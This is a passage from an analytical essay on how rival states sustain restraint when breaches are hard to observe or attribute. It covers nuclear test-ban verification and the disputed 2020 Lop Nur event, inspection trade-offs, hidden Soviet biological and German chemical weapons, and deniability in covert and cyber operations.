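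Better seismology explains part of the American retreat, because research had shown that the Soviet Union had fewer confusing earthquakes than Washington had assumed, but it cannot explain why the two sides stuck at seven and three inspections a year. Suppose there were 100 ambiguous events a year and inspectors chose among them at random. If one was a test, three visits would have a 3 per cent chance of reaching it and seven visits a 7 per cent chance. If ten were tests, the chances of reaching at least one would be 27 and 53 per cent. Real inspectors would choose better than at random, but they could also visit the right place and find nothing.

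Seismologists could not say whether 27 per cent was adequate, because under the condition for holding back, the detection probability a state needs depends on its rival's temptation. Americans disagreed about how much the Soviet Union could gain from a few small underground tests. Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. Khrushchev had to win support at home too. In April 1963 he complained to the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three inspections, believing that Washington would agree, but the Americans then asked for more. The negotiators never settled how large an area each inspection could cover, which would have affected the chance of detection as much as the number of inspections did.

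In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. They had banned what each could verify from its own territory. As a result, testing moved underground on a large scale. The nuclear powers continued testing there to develop new weapons, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a post on the blog of an international medical movement to abolish nuclear weapons.

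### Restraint since the 1990s and the meaning of zero

The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises stopped testing one after another. The Soviet Union last tested in October 1990, Britain in November 1991, the United States in September 1992, and France and China in 1996. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

The CTBT has 188 signatories but cannot enter into force until nine more of the states it lists ratify it. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Signature carries some legal weight, so the present restraint is not purely tacit. But nobody can demand an inspection, and each of the three relies mainly on expecting the other two not to test.

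The states disagree about what they are refraining from. The treaty bans any nuclear explosion without defining one. Liang reports that the negotiating parties all understood it to ban any explosion that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, meaning one that grows instead of dying out. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, say that there is no agreed definition and that "zero yield" is more a political distinction than a technical one. The two accounts are partly compatible, since governments can share a reading without writing it into the text, though an unwritten understanding is easier to dispute later.

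Even if a zero limit were perfectly defined, no distant seismometer could tell an experiment just within it from one just over it. The Los Alamos experiments of 1960 and 1961 would probably have fallen on both sides. Zero stands out from every other limit, which is what Schelling thought rivals needed, but the limit that distant sensors can check is hundreds of tonnes higher.

Rodgers and Bermudez suggest, as a fallback if Washington insists on testing, that governments might permit very small tests, perhaps below 500 tonnes, and monitor them openly. Such a rule would be easier to verify, but it would allow much of what the ban is meant to prevent. According to the National Academies, tests between 100 tonnes and a kiloton could help a state improve its implosion designs and prove compact weapons. Tests below 100 tonnes could be useful for safety work and for simple low-yield devices.

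### The alleged test of 22 June 2020

The gap between zero and 500 tonnes became the subject of a public dispute in February 2026. The US under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide its tests (DiNanno 2026, in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He also said that China had been preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, but gave no yield for the 2020 event.

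Eleven days later another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, presented the seismic evidence. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away, at China's Lop Nur test site. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. *Not My Fault* (Dengler, 2026) notes that the Chinese tests of the 1990s registered between magnitude 4.9 and 6.5. Even the smallest of those shook the ground more than a hundred times as strongly as the event Yeaw described.

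People have often quoted only one of the CTBTO's two statements. On 6 February, Floyd said the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. On 17 February, Floyd (2026) added that it had recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the network's data alone could not establish their cause with confidence. Floyd's coordinates for them are about sixty kilometres apart, though estimates for such weak signals are rough. The single explosion Yeaw described does not obviously account for both events.

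NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, found its own trace of the event. The compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But natural earthquakes can look like that too, particularly when only one good station has recorded them, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the American claim. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, said that an ordinary test of that magnitude would have a yield of perhaps tens of tonnes, while a decoupled one might have reached hundreds of tonnes or even a kiloton (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). Those numbers fit the Academies' factors of 20 to 40 for hard rock, which would put a decoupled test that looked like 20 tonnes at 400 to 800 tonnes.

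Satellite images have been inconclusive. Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change, but the images covered only one part of a large site, and an explosion deep in an existing tunnel may leave no mark on the surface. They also remark that Lop Nur's salt lake suits decoupling, but Liang points out that China's past tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock, where decoupling works less well than in a salt dome.

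China denied the accusation. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026) reports Ambassador Li Song's argument that Floyd's first statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation is groundless. The statement does not demonstrate this, because the network cannot reliably identify a test that small. The American case also has a gap, since Yeaw would not say whether Washington had any intelligence beyond the seismic readings. PISM infers high confidence from the fact that no authorised member of Congress has disputed the finding, but people with access to secret intelligence are seldom free to argue about it in public.

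The public evidence does not prove the allegation. The signal looks more like an explosion, but a weak record from one station cannot rule out an earthquake, and seismic waves alone cannot distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one. If it was a nuclear test, it may not have been a planned breach. Rodgers and Bermudez mention an American safety experiment in 1957 that unexpectedly yielded 500 tonnes, and think a Chinese accident is possible.

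China would have more to learn from a deliberate test than the United States would, because it has carried out only 45 tests to America's 1,054. It is less clear that China needs to test. PISM argues that it could expand its arsenal with existing designs, though new low-yield or smaller warheads might give it a reason. Unlike many accusations of secret conduct, this dispute is only about detection, since nobody doubts that China would be responsible for any nuclear explosion at Lop Nur.

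### Has anyone resumed?

The accusation came after President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 30 October 2025 to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) write in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that some people thought Trump meant missiles, because the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests warheads. DiNanno's speech linked the order to alleged Russian and Chinese tests that produced a nuclear yield. On that reading, "equal" might mean very small tests rather than the huge blasts of the Cold War, but DiNanno did not say so.

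Beijing called the accusation a pretext for American testing, as one would expect if China had tested. If China did not test, the dispute resembles the private misperception that Acemoglu and Wolitzky modelled, in which one side reacts to a hostile act that the other knows it never committed.

No state had openly resumed explosive nuclear testing by mid-November 2026. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that favours the test ban, said in *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the Trump administration had taken no active steps towards explosive tests that year, though Kimball believed the White House was still exploring its options. In the association's October talk of the same title, Kimball repeated that no state was openly violating the test-ban treaty. On 15 November Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, said that tests might resume somewhere and that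 Russia would respond if they did, according to Moskva 24's *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление ядерных испытаний в мире* (2026).

Washington has since 2019 accused Russia of small tests, and now accuses China as well, yet it has not resumed testing itself. This could be leniency towards doubtful breaches, of the kind that helped subjects in the laboratory games, or it could be self-interest. In *Experts*, Losey (2025) consulted experts who expected other countries to follow an American test with their own and use the chance to catch up. The United States has already carried out about a thousand tests and may hold back partly because it has little to gain from more. If so, its restraint is weaker evidence of how well restraint survives suspicion.

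For now the United States is working to improve detection. On 30 September 2026 its nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel, with tracers that mimic radioactive leakage, and recorded the results with seismic, infrasound, electromagnetic and other sensors. NNSA (2026) says the experiment focused on recognising decoupled explosions. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that similar work between 2021 and 2023 may explain why American accusations have become more definite. If so, a rise in reported breaches could come from better analysis of old data rather than a change in China's activity.

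Inspection would help more, but the treaty's inspectors cannot carry one out until the treaty enters into force. Floyd told Kommersant in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) that about 250 experts from more than sixty countries rehearsed an inspection in Namibia in November 2026, with planted evidence and a team playing the inspected state. The nuclear powers could arrange their own monitoring sooner. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American nuclear weapons agency, proposed that the United States, Russia and China monitor each other's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors.

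China raised the idea of reciprocal visits with American officials in 2026, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), which cites CNN. The two sides have discussed visits to American national laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, also relays Western reports. It adds that Washington is willing to talk about test sites, but that Trump and President Xi Jinping did not discuss visits when they met in September. Visitors with detectors could check that a future experiment stayed below the threshold, but they would learn much less about what happened in June 2020 unless China let them drill.

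## Breaches that cannot be seen, and the price of inspection

A state partly chooses how observable its conduct is. China could settle much of the argument about Lop Nur by letting outsiders drill there, and the Soviet Union could have ended the dispute over ambiguous tremors by admitting as many inspectors as Washington wanted. A state that keeps inspectors out may be hiding a breach, but it may also be protecting unrelated secrets.

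### Opening up

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models a state's choice between staying closed and accepting inspection. The state can secretly try to acquire new arms. Its rival watches for signs of this and can respond with sanctions, an arms build-up of its own or an attack. If the state stays closed, the rival has only its own spies and satellites to rely on. Inspectors make cheating easier to detect, but they may also find targets for an air strike or contacts for a coup.

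A deal without inspections is the closest thing in the model to tacit restraint, because each side knows only what it can find out for itself. Such a deal is possible if a state that cheats puts at least as much at risk as it can expect to gain. The expected gain is the chance that the secret effort succeeds, multiplied by how much better off the new arms would leave the state than punishment would, minus the cost of the effort. The amount at risk is everything the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, since the rival could offer up to that much as a reward for compliance. The state loses this reward only if the rival detects the effort before it succeeds, or if the effort succeeds and the state reveals its new arms to bargain with them.

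The faster a state can arm in secret, the more likely its rival must be to detect the effort if the deal is to hold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret effort costs 0.1 and has a 5 per cent chance of success in each period. Success is worth 5 more than punishment, the deal saves the two sides 0.5 between them, and a payoff in the next period is worth 0.9 times the same payoff now. The rival must then have at least a 24 per cent chance of detecting an effort that has not yet succeeded. If the chance of success rises to 8 per cent, the rival needs at least a 54 per cent chance of detecting it.

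The amount of monitoring a limit needs also depends on how much a state would gain by cheating. Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating on it would change the balance of power less. Limits of zero have the same weakness in Fearon's model of breakout.

They also imagine inspectors who learn nothing except whether a state is cheating. Some level of inspection would then make a deal possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect inspection, the rival would learn of the arming at once and respond as it would have without a deal, so the cheat would gain nothing by signing one. In the earlier numerical example, no detection was good enough once T passed 21, because there the cheat enjoyed a full year's gain before the rival could react.

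Real inspectors see more than that, so a deal needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. If deterring cheating requires more openness than this limit allows, no deal is possible. This transparency–security trade-off is severe when the banned item is small, quick to make or easily mistaken for something civilian, because inspectors must then look in more places. It is also severe when other secrets lie close by. A ban on making fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, needs inspections at a few large plants, whereas a ban on turning that material into bombs could mean searching many military bases.

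The model has no false alarms. Coe and Vaynman think a modest number would leave their conclusions intact but make deals harder to sustain, as false alarms did in the simpler model of detection.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Iraq came very close to building a nuclear weapon before the Gulf War of 1991, and it hid much of the work from the United States. It kept most of its biological programme hidden for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. American officials therefore had good reason to doubt that their own intelligence would catch Iraq if it cheated again.

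Giving inspectors full access could have reassured Iraq's adversaries, but it would have endangered Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. The presidential palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work, and Saddam also lived in them. The Special Security Office both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. On tapes captured later, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether giving way to the inspectors would threaten the regime.

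Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. Senior American officials took its obstruction as evidence of guilt, and in 2002 the intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that the programmes continued. This false alarm contributed to the invasion of 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted any inspection and the war would not have happened. That is less certain, because Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, so it had another reason not to want permanent inspectors.

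Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. The naval treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 did not provide for inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one soon "from one source or another". Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but not a large one. Soldiers and aircraft were harder to count in advance, since a government could call up conscripts or switch an airliner factory to bombers.

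Allied supervisors inspected Germany closely after 1919, and British and French officials thought the inspections had worked. France wanted similar inspections in any wider agreement. Britain refused because it wanted to hide weakness rather than a forbidden weapon. Some of its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty feared that inspectors would expose the "bareness of the cupboard". France would then see that Britain's promise to defend it was worth little.

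The naval limits suppressed competition in large warships until the mid-1930s. After political changes at home, Japan's government no longer wanted the agreement and announced its withdrawal, so a hidden breach did not cause the collapse.

American officials recognised the problem early in the Cold War. A CIA estimate of 1951 advised limiting inspections to protect American secrets, even though it held that only unrestricted inspection could ensure full Soviet disclosure. In an appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman compare two attempts to limit long-range missiles. In 1964 the United States publicly proposed a freeze with extensive inspections, but its officials privately concluded that inspections of some production plants would not be in its interest. American negotiators sometimes offered inspections they would not have accepted themselves, confident that Moscow would refuse. The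 SALT I agreement of 1972 needed no inspectors because it limited silos and submarines, which satellites could count, instead of the missiles inside them.

Satellites were less useful for monitoring the mobile missiles covered by the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned land-based missiles of intermediate range. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that Soviet inspectors could use the same right to visit American factories and learn about stealth technology. American engineers found a less intrusive method. The Soviet Union built the banned SS-20 in the same plant as the permitted SS-25, and the two missiles had identical first stages. A scanner at the plant's exit measured the second stage through the closed canister, so inspectors could tell the two apart without seeing how the SS-25 worked.

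Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that inspection was less dangerous than their generals claimed. When the chief of the General Staff warned that inspectors in Europe would see weak and disorganised divisions, the politicians on the Politburo overruled him. Coe and Vaynman take this as a new judgement that the trade-off between transparency and security was mild. But Mikhail Gorbachev's government also wanted better relations with Washington, and governments that fear each other less will worry less about what inspectors might see. The INF case does not show how much each influence mattered.

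Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases show that the trade-off blocked particular inspection proposals, but nobody can tell how much of that spending better inspection arrangements would have saved.

### What an inspector would see

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to use the technology itself to predict how severe the trade-off will be. Almost all military technology has civilian counterparts, and Vaynman and Volpe describe this overlap with two properties.

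Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look alike, come from the same development process and appear in the same kinds of places, and on how quickly a state could convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, whereas many military drones look just like civilian ones. When distinguishability is low, a rival needs closer monitoring to be sure nobody is cheating.

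Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, which depends partly on its price. It determines how much inspectors would learn beyond what they came to check. An inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but one at a drone factory may learn about the production base for many military drones, as well as commercial secrets such as the design of power systems.

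Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms, from early firearms to cyber weapons. They wrote a case study of each, graded both properties as high or low, and recorded whether states had reached any arms control agreement and how they monitored it. Five technologies changed enough over time to need two entries, for a total of 29 episodes.

| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Episodes | With an agreement | Examples |
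|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | 2 | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970, early space technology |
| Easy to tell apart | High | 16 | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | 6 | 3 | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons, early rockets |
| Hard to tell apart | High | 5 | 1 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, biotechnology since 1953 |

When military use was easy to recognise, states could choose among several ways of monitoring if integration was low. If integration was high, they protected their secrets by relying on their own intelligence or restricting inspections to certain places and times. Inspectors checking the Korean armistice, for example, could count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

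Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore needed intrusive inspections. Governments accepted them because nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors would learn little about anything outside the nuclear industry. In 1967 West German officials worried about industrial espionage, but only in that industry, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb.

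Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone", because a rival needs to see a great deal and the inspected state would risk too much by showing it. The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system of verification. The superpowers' talks on anti-satellite weapons, which fell in the same zone, failed. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall there too, because its military systems look like civilian ones and its algorithms are too valuable to reveal, though it might be possible to inspect AI chips without exposing the algorithms. For such technologies they suggest restricting what states do instead of what they possess, and accept that a violation would then be discovered only after it had done damage.

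They judge 23 of the 29 episodes to support their theory strongly, one moderately and none to contradict it. The count overstates how independent these judgements are, because the same two researchers drew the boundaries between technologies, weighed the evidence and decided how well the results fitted. Chemical weapons and modern biotechnology show how much one decision can change the results. Both are graded as hard to distinguish, with low military and high civilian integration, yet chemical weapons appear in the third row of the table and biotechnology in the fourth. If chemical weapons moved to the fourth row, the third would have agreements in two out of five cases and the fourth in two out of six, and the difference between the rows would almost vanish. If biotechnology moved to the third row instead, the figures would be four out of seven and none out of four, a sharper contrast than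 the published one.

The distinction between easy and hard to tell apart holds up better. There were agreements in all 18 of the easy episodes but only 4 of the 11 hard ones. But these "agreements" vary widely and include terms that victors imposed on defeated countries. Other causes are also plausible in some episodes. For example, nobody has limited motor vehicles, but probably few governments wanted to.

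The two studies also explain the success of SALT I differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the rockets had changed, as military missiles moved into silos while space launchers grew larger and stayed on open pads. Their best evidence is a 1971 American intelligence estimate, which credited the Soviet designs with making the two easier to tell apart. Better satellites and the new designs made monitoring easier at about the same time, so we can't determine from one treaty which mattered more.

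Moreover, both studies explain agreements, but states can refrain from an act without an agreement or break one they have signed. Two cases test how far poor observability explains states' behaviour as well as their treaties.

### Soviet biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but gives nobody a right to inspect. The Soviet Union joined it and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, hiding much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly served civilian medicine and industry. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Moscow blamed on tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious but understood the size of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

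Poor observability helps explain how this breach occurred despite a treaty, because equipment that grows microbes for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. Concealment let Soviet leaders run the programme for well over a decade with little diplomatic penalty, but it does not explain why they wanted the weapons. Mistrust may be part of the reason. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later recalled believing that the United States had a secret programme too, until he visited American sites in 1991.

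The United States gave up its germ weapons in 1969 and did not go back to them. It could not retaliate for a Soviet programme whose size it did not know, and American officials had never valued these weapons much. The United States therefore kept holding back while the Soviet Union secretly cheated, and an observer who looked only at American behaviour would have wrongly concluded that restraint had succeeded.

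Even after discovering the Soviet programme, the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, according to a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Coe and Vaynman quote. It passed up the chance of routine inspections at Russian sites "primarily to protect its own biodefense program". American officials knew by then how far their rival had cheated, and many doubted that Russia had stopped, yet they still put their own secrets first. This is strong evidence that the trade-off influences governments, but weaker evidence that inspections would have stopped the Soviet programme, since inspectors would have had the same difficulty telling a vaccine plant from a weapons plant.

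### German nerve agents

In the Second World War, hidden weapons may have had the opposite effect. German chemists had discovered tabun and sarin, nerve agents far deadlier than the gases of the previous war, and Germany produced thousands of tonnes of tabun. The Allies had nothing like them. *The Chemical Warfare Service* (Kleber and Birdsell, 1966), the US Army's official history, reports that British and American intelligence heard rumours of a new German gas but did not guess what it was until troops captured some near the end of the war. The United States had not ratified the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas, but President Roosevelt had declared that American forces would use gas only in retaliation.

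By June 1944, Germany had a great deal to gain from using gas. General Omar Bradley thought that even a light sprinkling of persistent gas on Omaha Beach would have been decisive. German leaders would have been even more tempted if they had known that they alone had nerve agents.

The main evidence that they did not know comes from Otto Ambros, a chemist and director of IG Farben, who testified before the Nuernberg Military Tribunal about a conference with Hitler on 15 May 1943. When Hitler asked what the other side was doing, Ambros said that countries with plenty of ethylene might be able to make more mustard gas than Germany. Hitler answered that Germany had a monopoly on tabun, but Ambros disagreed, claiming that tabun had been public knowledge since 1902 and that patents described both gases. The rest of the testimony, reproduced on the French history website PHDN, includes a warning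 that other countries could soon copy the gases and make far more of them. Ambros named Robert Ley, Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann as supporters of gas warfare and said that its advocates tried again in August 1944.

Ambros was a defendant and had a strong motive to say he had helped prevent a gas war. The story helped him, since an opinion in the case, reproduced by the Mazal Library, credits him with taking part in the dissuasion. His claim about tabun was also probably false. Dinan, a researcher whose work HistoryNet describes, searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and found no mention of tabun. The patent was secret, and Dinan argues that Ambros must have known this and deliberately misled Hitler. If Dinan is right, the mistake began inside the German government, but Allied secrecy still mattered because Hitler had no easy way to check what Ambros said.

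This evidence does not prove that Hitler believed Ambros. Kleber and Birdsell write only that the Germans "apparently believed" the Allies had discovered new gases too, and they give several other reasons for German restraint. Early in the war, Germany had little gas, and contaminated ground would have slowed its own advance. Its High Command planned for kinds of war that had no role for gas, an explanation the political scientist Jeffrey Legro has developed at length. Later, the Allies controlled the air and could have drenched German cities with mustard gas, while Germany had no large stock of protective clothing and its transport was breaking down. Kleber and Birdsell also mention Hitler's personal dislike of gas. *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It*, a History channel article, finds little or no solid evidence for the common claim that this dislike came from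 his own gassing in 1918.

Fear of ordinary gas may therefore have been enough. The Germans' mistaken belief that the Allies had nerve agents cannot account for restraint before 1943, and it was probably one influence among several after that. Kleber and Birdsell think the Germans also overestimated the Allies' capacity for gas warfare. From late 1943, American forces in Europe held about fourteen days' supply of gas for air attack, and any more would have had to come from the United States by aircraft and fast ship.

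In December 1943, a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari released mustard gas that the Allies had brought there in case they had to retaliate. According to The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War (That Never Happenned)*, the Allies hurried to cover this up because Germany might have concluded that a gas attack was imminent. Germany might then have used gas first, even though no attack was planned.

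An inspection could have corrected that kind of mistake. But inspectors with full access to Allied arsenals in 1944 would also have told Hitler that Germany alone had tabun. Britain had refused inspections before the war because its safety depended partly on other countries not knowing how weak it was. The Allies were in a similar position in 1944 but didn't realise it, because they did not know that nerve agents existed.

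## Deniability: knowing, proving and saying who did it

Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, that the risk of detection will not deter a state tempted to cheat unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. During the test moratorium of 1958–61, governments argued mostly about how to detect cheating, but Iklé considered what the injured state would do after detecting it.

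Iklé discussed four possible consequences for a violator. World opinion might turn against it. The injured country might react politically, take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, or go further than restoring it. Restoring the balance is a weak punishment for a state that no longer values restraint. In 1961, for example, the American nuclear tests did not take away Khrushchev's head start.

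Deniability makes all these responses harder, because states need evidence to rally world opinion against a breach and have to know whom to punish. It can therefore weaken restraint even when the breach itself is easy to see.

### Four thresholds

Before an injured government can openly hold another state responsible, it must learn of the act, identify who did it, obtain evidence that will convince others, and decide to accuse that state publicly. The guilty state can escape blame at any of these steps.

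Some victims do not know that a rival has attacked them, so they cannot punish it. While the Stuxnet worm was damaging centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or saboteurs at home, as Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky recount in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020).

Other victims see the act but blame the wrong state. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence carried out a cyberattack during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea and used North Korean internet addresses to deflect suspicion. Investigators can also make this mistake without such deception. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, intruders took sensitive data from American military networks. The Defense Department first blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi,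 where the attacks appeared to originate, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. A government that acts on such an error may end mutual restraint with a state that was still observing it.

A government may also know who did it but be unable to convince others. Russia at first denied sending soldiers without insignia into Ukraine in 2014. *Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) says that Western news organisations kept reporting Moscow's denials respectfully despite ample evidence of Russian involvement. It argues that such doubt slows down a body like NATO, and that the damage is done by the time the victim can investigate or retaliate. Russia was violating treaty obligations, not tacit restraint, but denial can delay the response to a breach of either. Sometimes a government has proof but cannot show it without exposing the source. This may be why American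 officials would not say whether they had any evidence about Lop Nur beyond the seismic readings.

Finally, a government may stay silent even when it has enough evidence to say who was responsible. The Obama administration knew in 2016 that Russia was interfering in the presidential election, but delayed telling the public, partly for domestic political reasons. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) mentions that the administration also reportedly decided to retaliate with covert cyber operations. Secret retaliation may punish the state responsible, but it does little to warn other states.

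### Plausible and implausible deniability

In 1948 the US National Security Council directed that covert operations should leave no evident sign of American responsibility, and that the government should be able to plausibly disclaim them if they were uncovered. Cormac and Aldrich argue that the usual idea of plausible deniability confuses whether others can see who is behind an act with whether the sponsor admits it. Deniability is plausible when the sponsor is neither apparent nor acknowledged, and implausible when the sponsor is apparent but does not admit responsibility.

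British officials drew a similar distinction in 1964, when the intelligence service MI6 and special forces were fighting supposedly secret wars in Yemen and Indonesia. They called an operation "untraceable" if nobody could prove Britain's part in it and, ideally, nobody would suspect it. In a "deniable" operation, Britain had probably connived and there was some evidence of this, but the government thought it could still deny involvement in Parliament or at the United Nations. The war in Yemen was deniable but hardly untraceable, since President Nasser of Egypt, whose interests it targeted, sent a Christmas card to the people running it.

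The victim of a deniable act, unlike the victim of an untraceable one, knows whom to blame, but deniability makes it easier for both governments to avoid a confrontation. A deniable act can also serve as a warning if the victim understands it. Britain hoped its raids would deter Indonesia, but they did not have the intended effect because communication within the Indonesian army was so poor.

Cormac and Aldrich conclude that covert action depends less on secrecy than on the sponsor's refusal to acknowledge it. They can only draw examples from operations that became known, and they accept that others may still be secret because the deception worked. Their cases show that implausible deniability is common, but not how common it is compared with plausible deniability.

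### Hiding behind the usual suspect

When several states could have carried out an attack, restraint between any two of them may depend on what the others do. Baliga and colleagues model a defender with several possible attackers, at most one of which can attack in each round. The defender sees an imperfect signal of whether an attack took place and who launched it, then decides whether to retaliate and against whom. It may respond to a false alarm, miss an attack or blame the wrong state.

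Suppose that an attacker loses 1 if it suffers retaliation. A state benefits from attacking if its gain exceeds the increase in its chance of suffering retaliation. Only the increase counts, because the defender sometimes punishes innocent states too. The defender gains y from any retaliation but also loses 1 if the target is innocent, so it retaliates when the probability that a suspect is guilty exceeds 1 − y. If y is a quarter, the defender has to be more than 75 per cent sure.

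A defender's confidence about who attacked it depends on how the suspects usually behave as well as on the technical evidence. When one state becomes more aggressive, the defender has more reason to blame that state for any given attack and less reason to blame the others. The others then run less risk of retaliation, so they attack more often too. Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States always hit back at Russia and China first, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity.

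Better detection can make matters worse. In one example, Israel and Saudi Arabia each have a one-in-three chance of being able to attack Iran in any round. At first Iran misses a third of all attacks. Better monitoring then lets it detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look like Saudi attacks.

| | Iran sees nothing | Evidence points to Israel | Evidence points to Saudi Arabia |
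|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli attack, before the improvement | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israeli attack, after the improvement | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi attack, before and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Before the improvement, Israel uses 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia uses half. Iran retaliates against Saudi Arabia whenever the evidence points to it, because no Israeli attack looks Saudi. When the evidence points to Israel, Iran is 76 per cent sure that Israel attacked, which is just enough for it to retaliate.

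After the improvement, most of the attacks that look Saudi are really Israeli, so Iran no longer retaliates for them. Saudi Arabia then attacks whenever it can. As a result, Iran's confidence in evidence pointing to Israel falls to 62 per cent and Iran stops retaliating for those attacks too, so Israel also attacks whenever it can. Attacks now occur in 67 of every hundred rounds, up from 43. Iran starts only one percentage point above the level at which it will retaliate, so the example shows that better detection can backfire, but not that it usually does.

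Seeking more certainty can also backfire, even when there is only one suspect. Suppose the United States learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but finds it in just a quarter of North Korean attacks. An apparent attack without the code now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States retaliates for it less often. In the numerical example, North Korea then attacks a third of the time instead of a quarter.

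In this model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, and so does detecting more attacks whose source is easy to identify. A defender also does better if it can commit to a retaliation policy in advance, though the best policy may be to retaliate less than it otherwise would when the evidence is ambiguous. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), an article on American strategy by Baliga and colleagues, recommends retaliating aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it is not.

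A state known for cyberattacks is a good one for other attackers to impersonate. Experts suspected the Chinese government of Titan Rain, a series of intrusions into American computer systems, but Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* explains that rogue Chinese civilians or another country could have been responsible. Washington appears to have been very reluctant to retaliate. If the Chinese government was behind Titan Rain, the possibility of an impostor protected it.

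The model leaves out much of what sustains restraint between rivals. In it, the defender acts on its own beliefs and never has to persuade allies or voters. An attacker risks only one act of retaliation, not the loss of a long and valuable period of restraint. The incidents that Baliga and colleagues describe are consistent with the mechanism, but they do not establish that one country's attacks encouraged another's.

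### Soviet pilots over Korea

A victim's silence can help the attacker, but the political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that it can also protect restraint. He finds that major powers almost always detect each other's covert interventions in foreign wars, but sometimes help hide them to keep the war limited.

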